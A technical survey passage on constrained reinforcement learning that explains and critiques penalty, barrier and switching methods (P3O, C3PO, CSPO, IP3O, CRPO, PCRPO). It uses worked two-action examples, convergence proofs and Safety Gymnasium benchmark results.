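The gradient of P3O's hinge penalty jumps from zero to full strength at the cost limit, so an excess of 0.001 pushes the policy back as hard as an excess of 0.3. In the two-action example with κ = 20, each small step over the limit of 0.4 therefore sent p, the probability of the risky action, far below the limit. A smaller learning rate shrinks these swings but also slows all other learning.

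Noise causes swings even if every update reaches the exact minimum of its loss. The agent estimates its cost from a batch, and with 100 steps per batch the standard error near the limit is about 0.05. If the batch understates the cost by that much, the hinge switches on too late and p ends at 0.45, while an overstatement of the same size leaves p at 0.35. About half the updates would leave the policy over the limit.

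*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues for starting the penalty before the policy reaches the limit, because the Lagrangian method reacts only after a violation and may then overshoot. Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization (C3PO) also acts early, by limiting how much of the remaining slack one update may use. Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) instead increases the penalty with the amount by which cost exceeds the limit, and adjusts it for how steeply cost changes with the network's parameters.

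### C3PO: a threshold inside the limit

C3PO is a first-order version of C-TRPO, a second-order method by the same three researchers. Write b = (1−γ)(d − J_C(π_k)) for the current policy's slack, in the units of the cost surrogate, and u = E[r·A_C]/b for the fraction of it that an update is predicted to use. C-TRPO adds a multiple of

D_B = −u − log(1 − u)

to the KL divergence that defines its trust region. D_B is zero when the predicted cost stays the same and goes to infinity as u approaches 1. The trust region therefore contains only policies that the surrogate predicts to be feasible, and it shrinks as the slack runs out.

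The name "central path" comes from barrier methods, which solve a problem repeatedly with a weaker and weaker barrier. The solutions trace a path that reaches the limit only at the end. Milosevic and colleagues argue that a neural-network policy that reaches the limit too early may get stuck there in a local optimum with a feasible cost but a poor reward.

Because D_B depends only on u, capping D_B for an update that raises cost is the same as capping u at some fraction w. C3PO makes this cap a hinge and minimizes

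−E[ r·A_R ] + κ·max( 0, E[ r·A_C ] − min(b, w·b) ), with 0 < w < 1.

In practice, C3PO uses PPO's clipped reward loss and P3O's clipped cost term, with b replaced by min(b, w·b). If the policy has slack, b is positive and the minimum is w·b, so the penalty starts once the update has used a fraction w of the slack. If the policy is over the limit, b is negative and the minimum is b, so the loss is the same as P3O's. If the loss always used w·b, the penalty on an infeasible policy would switch off after the policy had removed only a fraction w of its excess. Setting w = 1 gives P3O everywhere.

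The experiments use w = 0.05, which corresponds to a cap on D_B of about 0.0013. From p = 0.3 in the two-action example, the slack is 0.1 and the first update stops at 0.305, whereas P3O would go to 0.4. Each further update uses 5% of the remaining slack, so p comes within 0.01 of the limit after 45 updates. From p = 0.6, the target of C3PO's first update is 0.4.

The hinge is as abrupt as before. With κ = 30 and the step size from the earlier example, crossing the threshold would reduce p by 0.29. But the threshold now lies below the limit, so a small overshoot does not necessarily violate the constraint.

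C3PO also responds unevenly to noise. When a batch's cost estimate is too high and exceeds the limit, the update removes the whole apparent excess, but when the estimate is too low, the update uses only 5% of the apparent slack. With 100 steps per batch, the upward and downward moves balance at about p = 0.345. The policy is then feasible most of the time but earns less reward. The loss has no such bias when the cost measurements are exact.

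Milosevic and colleagues prove that the hinge and the cap on D_B lead to the same solutions for a suitable w and a large enough κ. The proof uses the unclipped surrogate and covers updates that start from a feasible policy and are predicted to raise cost without exhausting the slack. The two methods differ for updates that lower cost, because the cap on D_B also limits reductions (to about 5.2% of the slack at this setting) and the hinge does not. The proof does not show that the practical algorithm follows the central path, and the paper leaves theoretical guarantees to future work.

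The algorithm allows κ to change between updates. Milosevic and colleagues say they used a linear schedule, but they list only κ = 30 in their settings, with no starting or final value.

### How C3PO performed

The tests used eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later benchmark with speed-limit and navigation tasks. The cost limit was 25, and the tests used five seeds and 10 million steps. The baselines were P3O, C-TRPO, CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version of the Lagrangian method, and P2BPO, which replaces P3O's hinge with a smooth curve. The table shows average reward, then average cost, for C3PO and the two algorithms it builds on.

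| Task | C3PO | P3O | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 / 15.0 | 3,122 / 21.2 | 3,019 / 13.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 / 13.3 | 3,020 / 27.0 | 2,841 / 12.1 |
| Humanoid | 5,389 / 1.2 | 5,492 / 4.2 | 5,746 / 12.2 |
| Hopper | 1,674 / 9.9 | 1,633 / 14.6 | 1,621 / 17.7 |
| CarButton | 2.3 / 53.4 | 0.2 / 40.9 | 1.1 / 34.0 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 37.9 | 5.7 / 17.1 | 19.3 / 23.3 |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 / 5.0 | 0.9 / 13.1 | 29.5 / 20.2 |
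| PointPush | 4.5 / 20.2 | 0.7 / 14.1 | 1.0 / 25.3 |

C3PO's clearest gain over P3O was on RacecarCircle, where it earned far more reward at a lower cost. On Hopper and PointPush it had the highest reward of any algorithm that met the limit. But it met the limit on six of the eight tasks, no more than P3O did, and on CarButton its cost was more than twice the limit. The paper's claim of tighter constraint satisfaction is based partly on an interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarter of scores. The two tasks where C3PO exceeded the limit, CarButton and PointGoal, make up a quarter of the total, so this average may leave out most of its violations.

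The smaller threshold cannot explain those violations, because C3PO and P3O have the same loss, apart from κ, when the policy is over the limit. The cause may be the schedule for κ or a difference in implementation. Milosevic and colleagues did not vary w or κ, so their experiments do not show how much the receding threshold contributes.

### CSPO: scaling the correction by steepness

Belouadah and colleagues start from the predicted excess over the limit,

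g(θ) = J_C(π_k) − d + E[ r·A_C ]/(1−γ).

Its gradient ∇g shows how the predicted cost responds to the network's parameters, and the length of the gradient, ‖∇g‖, measures how steep that response is. Suppose the policy is over the limit and we want the shortest parameter step Δ that removes a fraction α of the excess. To first order, this means

minimize ½‖Δ‖² subject to g + ∇gᵀΔ = (1−α)·g.

The shortest step runs directly against the gradient, so Δ = −c·∇g for some number c. Putting this into the constraint gives c = α·g/‖∇g‖², and hence

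Δ = −( α·g/‖∇g‖² )·∇g, with length ‖Δ‖ = α·g/‖∇g‖.

CSPO turns this step into a penalty. With ν as the usual multiplier, it minimizes

−E[ r·A_R ] + ν·g + (α/2)·ω·max(0, g)², where ω = 1/‖∇g(θ_k)‖²,

with clipped reward and cost terms. The algorithm computes ω once per batch and then treats it as a constant, which takes one extra gradient evaluation. At the start of the batch, the gradient of the squared term is α·ω·g·∇g, so plain gradient descent on that term with a learning rate of 1 takes exactly the step Δ.

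With an excess of 0.1, α = 0.3, and a single parameter, the step is 0.015 if cost has a slope of 2 and 0.06 if the slope is 0.5. Both steps reduce the excess by 0.03. A plain hinge with κ = 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 would reduce it by 0.08 when the slope is 2 and by 0.005 when the slope is 0.5. The hinge's steps are longest where cost is most sensitive to the parameter, and they stay that long even when the excess is tiny.

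With a squared penalty alone, the policy would settle above the limit, as the section on exact penalties showed, so CSPO still needs the multiplier ν. Together, the multiplier and the penalty give cost a weight of ν + α·ω·max(0, g). The second term responds immediately to the excess, while ν builds up from batch to batch.

Suppose the two-action policy has one parameter, the log-odds of the risky action, and starts at p = 0.4 with ν = 0. Each update takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 and adds the measured excess to ν. With the multiplier alone, p climbs to about 0.69 before falling. With CSPO's extra term and α = 0.85, p peaks at 0.47 and then declines without falling below the limit. The decline is slow because p stays above the limit until ν reaches 1. After ten updates, p is still 0.438.

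The practical algorithm makes up to ten passes over each batch at a learning rate of 0.0003, instead of taking steps of the derived length. The paper suggests the Adam optimizer, which rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size. The weight ω then mainly changes the balance between cost and reward.

Gradient estimates are also noisy, so CSPO limits ω to a fixed range and averages it over successive batches. The published routine computes ω from the gradient of E[r·A_C], without the factor 1/(1−γ) that appears in g. At γ = 0.99, this makes ω 10,000 times larger than its derived value, unless the range limit reduces it.

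### Which of CSPO's theorems cover the algorithm

Proposition 3.2, the equivalence result, concerns CSPO's constrained problem. Adding the squared term leaves the problem's first-order optimality conditions unchanged, because the term and its gradient are both zero at any feasible policy. This holds for any positive weight on the term, but it does not show that training reaches a policy that satisfies those conditions.

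Belouadah and colleagues also derive a bound on the number of steps needed to get within ε of a stationary point. The bound grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by 64. It applies to an idealized version of CSPO that takes one policy step for each multiplier step and keeps the multiplier below a fixed maximum. In practice, CSPO takes many policy steps per batch, on a clipped loss that changes with every batch.

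Proposition 4.1 is one of two further results that come closer to the practical loop. It holds ν and ω constant, as CSPO does within a batch, and shows that the smallest squared gradient norm among T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The proof requires plain gradient descent on a smooth loss, but clipping makes the loss non-smooth.

Under Proposition 4.2, a small enough gradient step reduces the predicted excess whenever that excess is above roughly G_R·G_g/α, where G_R and G_g are upper bounds on the lengths of the reward and cost gradients. At p = 0.6 in the log-odds example, the threshold is about 0.07. Below it, the reward gradient may still dominate unless ν is large enough. This is why a larger α starts the recovery at a smaller violation, but the result applies to the surrogate, not the true cost. It can also fail once clipping has removed the cost gradient. None of the four results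 covers the whole practical algorithm.

### CSPO's results and ablations

Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks against 11 baselines, with five seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. They set α to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. Besides final scores, they measured recovery time, the average number of epochs from the start of a violation until the policy was feasible again. (An epoch is 20,000 steps.)

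The most informative comparisons are with PPO-Lagrangian, which is CSPO with α = 0, and with APPO. *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2023) introduced APPO to reduce oscillation. Like CSPO, APPO combines a multiplier with a squared penalty, but it does not scale the penalty by steepness.

| Task | CSPO reward / cost | CSPO recovery | APPO recovery | PPO-Lagrangian recovery |
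|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 14.0 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 9.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 / 15.5 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 26.3 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 20.7 |
| Swimmer | 91.4 / 4.8 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| CarButton | 0.70 / 23.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11.8 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| PointButton | 10.15 / 24.4 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 |

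CSPO finished under the cost limit on every task. Belouadah and colleagues claim in their conference slides that it had the highest reward among feasible methods on most tasks. HalfCheetah is a clear exception, where FOCOPS reached a reward of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3.

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks, which is good evidence that an immediate penalty reduces the multiplier's delay. But it did not always violate the limit less often. On Ant, it had about 123 violations, compared with 122 for PPO-Lagrangian.

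The evidence for steepness scaling is weaker. APPO recovered faster on three tasks, and the difference was small on several others. CSPO earned more reward than APPO on Ant (3,232 against 2,961) and Hopper (1,692 against 1,230). Belouadah and colleagues say these comparisons isolate the benefit of their correction, but APPO also differs from CSPO in other ways. APPO's penalty starts below the limit whenever the multiplier is positive, and one coefficient controls both the penalty and the growth of the multiplier. Comparing CSPO with a version that sets ω = 1 would have been a cleaner test.

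Recovery also took longer where cost was steep. On Humanoid, it took 6.2 epochs for the steepest 30% of violations and 2.3 for the flattest 30%. The paper attributes this to deliberate caution, but the derived step removes the same fraction of the excess in both cases. The reward term may explain the difference, because a step towards more reward can also raise cost faster where cost is steep.

In tests on PointGoal, a larger α brought the policy back under the cost limit sooner but temporarily reduced reward. CSPO also adapted to several cost limits. Setting α automatically to the excess cost divided by the limit, capped at 1, controlled costs about as well as a fixed α but did not consistently improve reward.

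CSPO was less sensitive than PPO-Lagrangian to the multiplier's learning rate and starting value. Starting values from 0.001 to 0.05 gave similar results, but 0.1 made the agent so cautious that it left part of its cost allowance unused. The squared term is zero below the limit, so it cannot compensate for a multiplier that is too high.

### IP3O: a smooth penalty that starts early

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, blame instability near the limit on penalties that begin only after a violation. Their 2025 algorithm, IP3O, replaces P3O's hinge max(0, x), where x is the predicted excess, with a curve that equals x above the limit and

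a·( exp(x/a) − 1 )

below it. The slope is 1 at the limit and fades gradually inside it, at a rate set by the width a. The agent thus gets a small incentive to stay below the limit, and the force on the policy no longer jumps.

The smoothness can make the policy stop short of the constrained solution. In the two-action example, the loss is lowest at p = 0.4 − a·log κ for κ above 1, provided that this is positive. With κ = 2 and a = 0.1, the policy stops at 0.331, while the constrained solution is 0.4. Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that IP3O reaches a solution of the constrained problem whenever κ is at least the largest multiplier. That cannot be true in general, because the multiplier in this example is only 1. The gap can still be small in practice. With a multiplier of 1, κ = 20 and a = 0.5, the policy would stop 1.5 below a cost limit of 25.

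Hazra and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah and Humanoid fit this formula. A width of 0.5 kept the cost under the limit with a reasonable reward, while 0.1 earned more reward but often violated the limit. They used a different width for each of their three main benchmark suites, from 0.1 to 1, so IP3O still needs tuning.

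## CRPO: switching between reward and cost gradients

FOCOPS, CUP and the penalty methods all put a weight on cost, and many of their problems come from choosing or learning that weight. Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO; Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) avoids the weight by having each step either raise the reward or lower a cost.

### The algorithm

CRPO starts from any policy, feasible or not, with an empty list of eligible policies. It then repeats the following steps T times:

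1. Estimate Q_R(s,a) and Q_C(s,a), the expected reward and cost returns after taking action a in state s and following the current policy from then on. With several costs, each has its own Q_C.
2. Average the estimates of Q_C over the starting states and the policy's actions, which gives an estimate of J_C. This reuses the results of step 1, so it needs no further interaction with the environment.
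3. If every estimated cost return is at most d + η, where η is the switching tolerance, add the current policy to the list and take one step that raises J_R.
4. Otherwise, pick any cost that is above d + η and take one step that lowers it.

After the last step, CRPO draws one policy at random from the list, with equal probabilities, and outputs it.

A policy joins the list when it passes the test in step 3. The reward step that follows may produce a policy over the limit, but that policy joins only if it passes the next test. The random draw doesn't require storing the whole list, because one can keep a single policy and replace it with the n-th eligible one with probability 1/n. This gives every eligible policy the same chance of being selected.

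### Switching in convex optimization

CRPO adapts a method from convex optimization. In *Algorithms for Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints*, Lan and Zhou (2016) minimize a convex function f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0, where g is also convex and both functions are known only through random samples. Ordinary gradient methods would project each new point onto the feasible set, which takes far too much computation when g is an expectation.

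Their method, cooperative stochastic approximation, estimates g at the current point. It takes a step to reduce f if the estimate is within a tolerance, and a step to reduce g otherwise. After N steps, it outputs a weighted average of the points where the estimate was within the tolerance. With suitable step sizes and tolerances, the optimality gap in f and the constraint violation are each at most a constant divided by √N. No method can achieve a better rate for convex problems in general, but the rate improves to 1/N when both functions are strongly convex.

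Lan and Zhou derived their method from Polyak's subgradient method, which *Solving Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints Efficiently* (2021) dates to 1967. Polyak's method handles problems without noise and outputs the best point that passed the constraint check. *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods* (Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi, 2025) instead credits the switching idea to Naum Shor.

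Averaging works in a convex problem because the average point is at least as good as the points are on average. This fails for the parameters of a neural network, so CRPO draws one policy at random. Basu and Nandy (2019) had already extended cooperative stochastic approximation to several constraints in *Optimal Convergence for Stochastic Optimization with Multiple Expectation Constraints*, for convex problems and at the same 1/√N rate, although Xu and colleagues name support for several constraints as one of CRPO's advances over that method. The harder part of CRPO was proving convergence without convexity.

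Switching is also related to the hinge penalty in P3O. Upadhyay and colleagues point out that when a hinge has a large penalty factor, the cost gradient dominates whenever the penalty is active, so gradient descent moves in nearly the same direction as a switching method. However, P3O's cost steps grow with the penalty factor, while a switching method can use the same step size for reward and cost.

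### The natural policy gradient

CRPO leaves open how to take a step. Xu and colleagues analyze it with the natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade introduced in the early 2000s. For a policy with parameters θ, it is

F⁻¹∇J, where F = E[ ∇log π_θ(a|s) · ∇log π_θ(a|s)ᵀ ].

F is the Fisher information matrix. The ordinary gradient is the direction that increases return the most for a small change in parameters, while the natural gradient is the direction that increases it the most for a small change in KL divergence. The natural gradient has the same direction as H⁻¹g in CPO.

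The formula becomes much simpler for a tabular softmax policy, which has one parameter θ(s,a) for every action in every state:

π(a|s) = exp(θ(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(θ(s,a′)).

Adding the same number to all the parameters of a state leaves this policy unchanged. F is therefore singular, and a pseudo-inverse takes the place of its inverse. The natural gradient of J_R then amounts to Q_R(s,a)/(1−γ), so a reward step with step size α gives

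π_{t+1}(a|s) = π_t(a|s) · exp( αQ_R(s,a)/(1−γ) ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. A cost step has −Q_C in place of Q_R.

FOCOPS has almost the same formula for its target policy, with A_R − νA_C in the exponent and a temperature λ in place of (1−γ)/α. Using Q instead of the advantage makes no difference, because the two differ by the same amount for every action in a state. The main difference is the multiplier ν, which CRPO does not use. The Fisher matrix drops out of the tabular formula but returns when the policy is a neural network.

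### Switching in the two-action example

In the two-action problem, Q_R and Q_C are both 1 for the risky action and 0 for the cautious one. A reward step therefore adds α to the log-odds of the risky action, and a cost step subtracts α. Let α = 0.2 and η = 0.02. The cost limit is 0.4, so a policy passes the test if p ≤ 0.4 + η = 0.42.

At p = 0.400, the policy passes the cost check, so CRPO takes a reward step, which raises p to about 0.449. This policy fails the check, so a cost step returns p to 0.400. Training alternates between these two policies from then on, so half of the policies that the agent runs exceed the limit, although every eligible policy satisfies it.

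The policy settles into a similar alternation from other starting points. From p = 0.9, for example, CRPO first takes 13 cost steps in a row and arrives at about 0.401. With these settings, p never rises above 0.47 once a policy has passed the test, whereas p reached 0.81 on the same problem with the slowly adjusting multiplier in the first section. CRPO reacts faster because its choice depends only on the current policy's cost.

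The share of cost steps acts as a Lagrange multiplier. Upadhyay and colleagues argue informally that taking a cost step with probability ν/(1+ν), and an objective step otherwise, follows the gradient of the Lagrangian with multiplier ν on average, up to a constant factor. The correct multiplier in the example is 1, so half the steps should be cost steps.

Units still matter with switching. If the risky action cost 10 and the limit were 4, the multiplier would be 0.1 and one step in eleven would be a cost step. Each cost step would be ten times as long. One cost step would lower p from 0.449 to about 0.099, and ten reward steps would bring it back. The eligible policies would average only p ≈ 0.23, which earns little more than half the reward that the limit allows. Scaling the costs or giving all steps the same KL divergence avoids this.

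The tolerance also has to match the step size. With α = 0.01 and η still at 0.02, p settles between about 0.417 and 0.423. Every eligible policy in this range exceeds the limit of 0.4, because small steps let the policy settle near the edge of the tolerance.

So far the example has used exact costs. If the agent instead estimates the cost from 100 steps, the policy at p = 0.449 passes the test nearly a third of the time and is wrongly added to the list. The convergence theorem therefore requires accurate estimates as well as a small step size.

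### The convergence theorem

Let π* be the best feasible policy and π_out the policy that CRPO outputs. For tabular softmax policies and natural gradient steps, Theorem 1 in the CRPO paper gives two bounds that hold together with high probability:

J_R(π*) − E[ J_R(π_out) ] ≤ K·√(|S||A|) / ( (1−γ)^1.5·√T ),

E[ J_C(π_out) ] − d ≤ K′·√(|S||A|) / ( (1−γ)^1.5·√T ).

|S||A| is the number of state–action pairs, and K and K′ depend on the starting policy and the largest possible reward or cost per step. The expectations are over the random draw from the list. With several costs, the second bound holds for each of them.

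The theorem requires α and η to shrink in proportion to 1/√T, and it requires good estimates of Q before every policy step. Xu and colleagues obtain these estimates by temporal-difference learning, which corrects them repeatedly, roughly T times per policy step. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² policy steps and 1/ε⁴ corrections in total. The estimates converge only if the long-run distribution of states and actions is not degenerate under any policy. The first policy need not be feasible, and the proof does not assume that any policy has a cost strictly below the limit.

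The constants make the bounds loose. Suppose there are 100 state–action pairs, γ = 0.99, rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, and the starting policy has a KL divergence of 1 from the optimum. The bound on the reward gap is then 180,000/√T. No return can exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative until T reaches about 3.2 million policy steps.

The prescribed tolerance takes about 980,000 steps to fall to 0.02, even in the two-action problem and starting from the optimum. The step size α is then about 0.0007. With steps this small, nearly all the eligible policies have p just under 0.42, so the output almost certainly exceeds the limit by close to the full tolerance. This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds the violation but does not guarantee feasibility.

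### Why the proof works

Let D_t be the KL divergence D_KL(π*‖π_t) between the optimal policy π* and the current policy π_t, averaged over the states that π* visits. The proof tracks how D_t changes during training.

Kakade and Langford's identity, which CPO also uses, expresses the reward gap as an average of the current policy's advantages. Substituting the exponential update for those advantages turns the average into a difference between two KL divergences. For a reward step this gives

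α·( J_R(π*) − J_R(π_t) ) ≤ D_t − D_{t+1} + e_t,

and for a cost step

α·( J_C(π_t) − J_C(π*) ) ≤ D_t − D_{t+1} + e_t,

where e_t collects the estimation error and terms of order α².

CRPO takes a cost step only when the estimated cost is above d + η, while the optimum has a cost of at most d. Apart from estimation error, the left side of the second inequality is therefore at least αη, so each cost step brings the policy closer to the optimum by at least αη, minus a small error. With several costs, this holds for whichever violated cost CRPO picks, because π* satisfies every limit.

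Adding up all T steps gives

α·Σ ( J_R(π*) − J_R(π_t) ) + αη·N_C ≤ B,

where the sum is over the eligible policies, N_C is the number of cost steps, and B is D_0 plus all the errors. Because α shrinks as 1/√T, B stays bounded however long training lasts. The theorem sets η large enough that αηT/2 is at least B.

If fewer than half the steps were cost steps, at least T/2 policies are eligible. Dividing by α times their number shows that their average reward gap is at most 2B/(αT), which shrinks as 1/√T. If half or more were cost steps, αη·N_C is at least B, so the sum of the reward gaps cannot be positive. The eligible policies are then on average at least as good as π*, which is possible because eligible policies can slightly exceed the cost limit. The list of eligible policies cannot be empty, since T cost steps would make the left side at least 2B.

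Lan and Zhou's proof for the convex case has the same two branches, with a distance between points in place of the KL divergence.

The bound on cost is simpler. Every eligible policy passed the test, so its cost is at most d + η plus the estimation error. This bound applies to each eligible policy separately, whereas the bound on reward applies only to their average.

### The neural-network version

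A table is impractical when there are many states, so Theorem 2 covers a softmax policy whose scores come from a neural network with one hidden layer of m units. Training updates only the weights into the hidden layer. Networks of the same form estimate Q_R and Q_C, and a linear regression approximates the natural gradient.

Both bounds now have two parts. One shrinks as 1/√T, as before. The other is of order

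m^(−1/8) / (1−γ)^2.5,

apart from a logarithmic factor, and more training does not reduce it. It reflects the limits of what a network of width m can represent. Halving it takes a network 256 times as wide. At m = 128 and γ = 0.99, the expression is about 55,000, although rewards of at most 1 per step cannot add up to more than 100. The theorem leaves out constants, so this is not an exact bound, but it gives no useful guarantee for networks of ordinary size.

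The tolerance in the theorem contains a term proportional to m/√T, so wider networks need more steps to reach the same tolerance. The stated bound on violation has no factor of m in its 1/√T term, even though eligible policies may exceed the limit by the full tolerance.

The theorem also assumes that the input features are spread out and that the true Q functions belong to a class of infinitely wide networks. Two more assumptions limit the noise in the estimates. Xu and colleagues say the proof works without these two, but that the bounds then worsen faster as one demands a higher probability that they hold.

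### Is switching faster than a multiplier?

Xu and colleagues present the neural-network result as an improvement on primal-dual methods, which train the policy and a multiplier together. They compare CRPO's 1/√T rate for constraint violation with the T^(−1/4) rate that Dongsheng Ding and three colleagues proved in 2020, while the reward rates are equal.

The difference came from the 2020 proof. In an extended paper, *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (2022), Ding, Zhang and colleagues call their earlier rates for approximate policies sub-optimal. With a new analysis of the same primal-dual framework, they prove a rate of 1/√T for both reward and violation, plus an approximation error. They also reduce the number of sampled trajectories from order 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε⁴. CRPO therefore no longer has a better rate, though its proof does not make Ding and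 colleagues' assumption that some policy strictly satisfies the constraint.

Other papers prove faster rates for tabular problems with exact gradients. *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) reduces the number of steps from order 1/ε² to 1/ε with a new primal-dual method, and *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence* (2021) gives bounds of order log(T)/T. For problems with few constraints, *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (2022) gives a method whose number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

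Switching may be unable to match these rates. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that the switching method needs on the order of 1/ε² steps even on smooth convex problems, where gradient descent without constraints needs on the order of 1/ε. It needs more steps because the update direction changes abruptly at the constraint boundary, which softer switching rules are designed to avoid.

The rates also differ in which policies they cover. Ding and colleagues bound the average violation over all the policies in training, so slack in some can cancel excess in others. In the two-action example, a policy that swings between p = 0 and p = 0.8 could have an average violation of zero. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows such swings in a primal-dual method on another two-action problem. It also proves a rate for the final policy of a modified version, which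 adds a reward for randomness and a penalty on the multiplier. The rates in the table are for tabular policies and omit logarithmic factors.

| Result | Policy steps for an error of ε | Policies covered |
|---|---|---|
| CRPO | 1/ε² | A random eligible policy |
| Ding and colleagues | 1/ε² | The average over all policies |
| Lu and colleagues | 1/ε^3.5 | The final policy |

CRPO's guarantee on cost is stronger than a bound on the average cost over all policies, because each eligible policy must pass the test on its own. The guarantee does not cover the policies the agent runs during training, or the final policy.

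### Cartpole and Acrobot

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two classic control tasks with two costs each. In Cartpole, a cart balances a pole for up to 200 steps and earns a reward of 1 per step. It incurs one cost for entering any of five narrow bands of the track and another for letting the pole tilt by more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, a two-link arm earns reward for swinging its tip to a given height. It incurs one cost for applying torque in one direction while the first link swings anticlockwise, and another for doing so while the second link does. Acrobot episodes last 500 steps.

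The researchers compared CRPO with a primal-dual method that used the updates from the CPO paper, running each with ten random seeds. Both methods used policy networks with two hidden layers of 128 units and took TRPO steps. CRPO used η = 0.5 on both Cartpole and Acrobot. For the primal-dual method, they tried several learning rates for the multiplier and kept the best for each task, which was 0.005 for Cartpole and 0.0005 for Acrobot.

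In the learning curves, CRPO's costs fell below their limits sooner and then stayed close to them. The primal-dual method also ended up within the limits, but it repeatedly restricted the policy too much or too little and earned less reward. Achiam and colleagues observed the same over- and under-correction in 2017. The tenfold difference between the best learning rates supports the claim that the multiplier needs more tuning than η.

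Xu and colleagues say the faster drop in cost supports their theoretical comparison, but the switching rule's responsiveness is a more plausible explanation. The T^(−1/4) rate in that comparison was only an upper bound, and a better proof has since replaced it, so it gave no reason to expect slower learning. The experiments also covered only two small tasks and included no stronger baseline, such as CPO or Stooke and colleagues' PID multiplier.

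In another test on Acrobot, tolerances from 0.5 to 10 gave almost the same learning curves, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the tolerance η needs little tuning. But each cost can reach 500 in an episode, so even a tolerance of 10 is only 2% of the range. On a task with a cost limit of 25, the same tolerance would let the cost exceed the limit by 40%.

CRPO's published experiments use TRPO, whose steps require the Fisher matrix, so they do not show how well CRPO works as a first-order method. TRPO does avoid the problem with units, because every step has about the same KL divergence whatever the scale of the cost. The switching rule needs no multiplier with any optimizer, and Xu and colleagues list PPO as an option. With PPO, each step uses only gradients, but the convergence theorems cover natural gradient steps, not PPO's clipped loss.

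## Combining reward and cost gradients when they conflict

Near the cost limit, CRPO's reward steps and cost steps can undo each other, as they did in the two-action problem. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) presents PCRPO, an algorithm that uses both gradients when the cost is close to the limit instead of switching between them.

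### Three regimes around the limit

Let g_R = ∇J_R be the gradient that raises reward and g_C = −∇J_C the gradient that lowers cost. Two slack values, h⁻ ≤ 0 and h⁺ ≥ 0, define a band around the cost limit d. The update depends on where the estimated cost return falls:

- Below d + h⁻, PCRPO steps along g_R, as CRPO would.
- Above d + h⁺, it steps along g_C.
- Inside the band, it combines the two.

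PCRPO combines the reward and cost gradients according to the sign of their inner product g_R·g_C. If it is zero or positive, PCRPO uses the weighted sum w_R·g_R + w_C·g_C, where the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. This step does not make either objective worse to first order.

If the inner product is negative, the gradients conflict, and a weighted sum may help one objective at the other's expense. PCRPO then removes from each gradient its component along the other:

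g_R′ = g_R − ( g_R·g_C/‖g_C‖² )·g_C

g_C′ = g_C − ( g_R·g_C/‖g_R‖² )·g_R

and steps along w_R·g_R′ + w_C·g_C′. Since g_R′ is at right angles to g_C, moving along it leaves the cost unchanged to first order. In the same way, g_C′ leaves the reward unchanged. The projection comes from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, which Tianhe Yu and five colleagues published in 2020 for networks that learn several tasks at once.

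### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a policy has two parameters, with g_R = (1, 0) and g_C = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −1, so they conflict. Projecting g_R onto the line normal to g_C gives (0.5, 0.5), and projecting g_C onto the line normal to g_R gives (0, 1). Averaging the two projections gives the step direction (0.25, 0.75). Its inner product is 0.25 with g_R and 0.5 with g_C, so a small step raises the reward and lowers the cost.

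Without projection, the average would be (0, 0.5), which lowers the cost just as fast but leaves the reward unchanged. If the cost gradient were twice as long, the plain average would be (−0.5, 1) and the reward would fall. The projected average would be (0.25, 1.25), which raises the reward as much as it did with the shorter cost gradient.

If φ is the angle between the gradients, the projected step raises the reward at the rate w_R·‖g_R‖²·sin²φ and lowers the cost at the rate w_C·‖g_C‖²·sin²φ. Neither rate can be negative, but both go to zero as the gradients approach opposite directions.

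### Where the projected update stops

When the limit binds at the best feasible policy, g_R equals −ν·g_C, where ν is the Lagrange multiplier. The two gradients then point in opposite directions, so the projected update is correctly zero. However, the best policy for a slightly different limit satisfies the same condition with its own multiplier. PCRPO can therefore stop at any such policy inside the band, including one whose cost exceeds the actual limit.

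The two-action problem is an extreme case because the gradients are opposed at every p. With a band from 0.35 to 0.45 and the step size from the CRPO example, 0.2 in log-odds, two reward steps take the policy from p = 0.3 to 0.390, where it stays. From p = 0.9, 12 cost steps take it to 0.449, where it also stays, even though the limit is 0.4. The policy no longer oscillates, but its final value of p depends on where training started. With h⁺ = 0, the cost steps would continue to p = 0.354, which is below the limit.

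The convergence theorems for PCRPO don't rule this out. They assume smoothness (the gradients change at a rate of at most L as the parameters move) and a step size of at most 1/L. They bound the reward return minus the cost return, not the gap to the best feasible policy. In the two-action problem that difference is zero for every p, so the bound holds equally for 0.449 and 0.4.

### ESPO: more data when the gradients conflict

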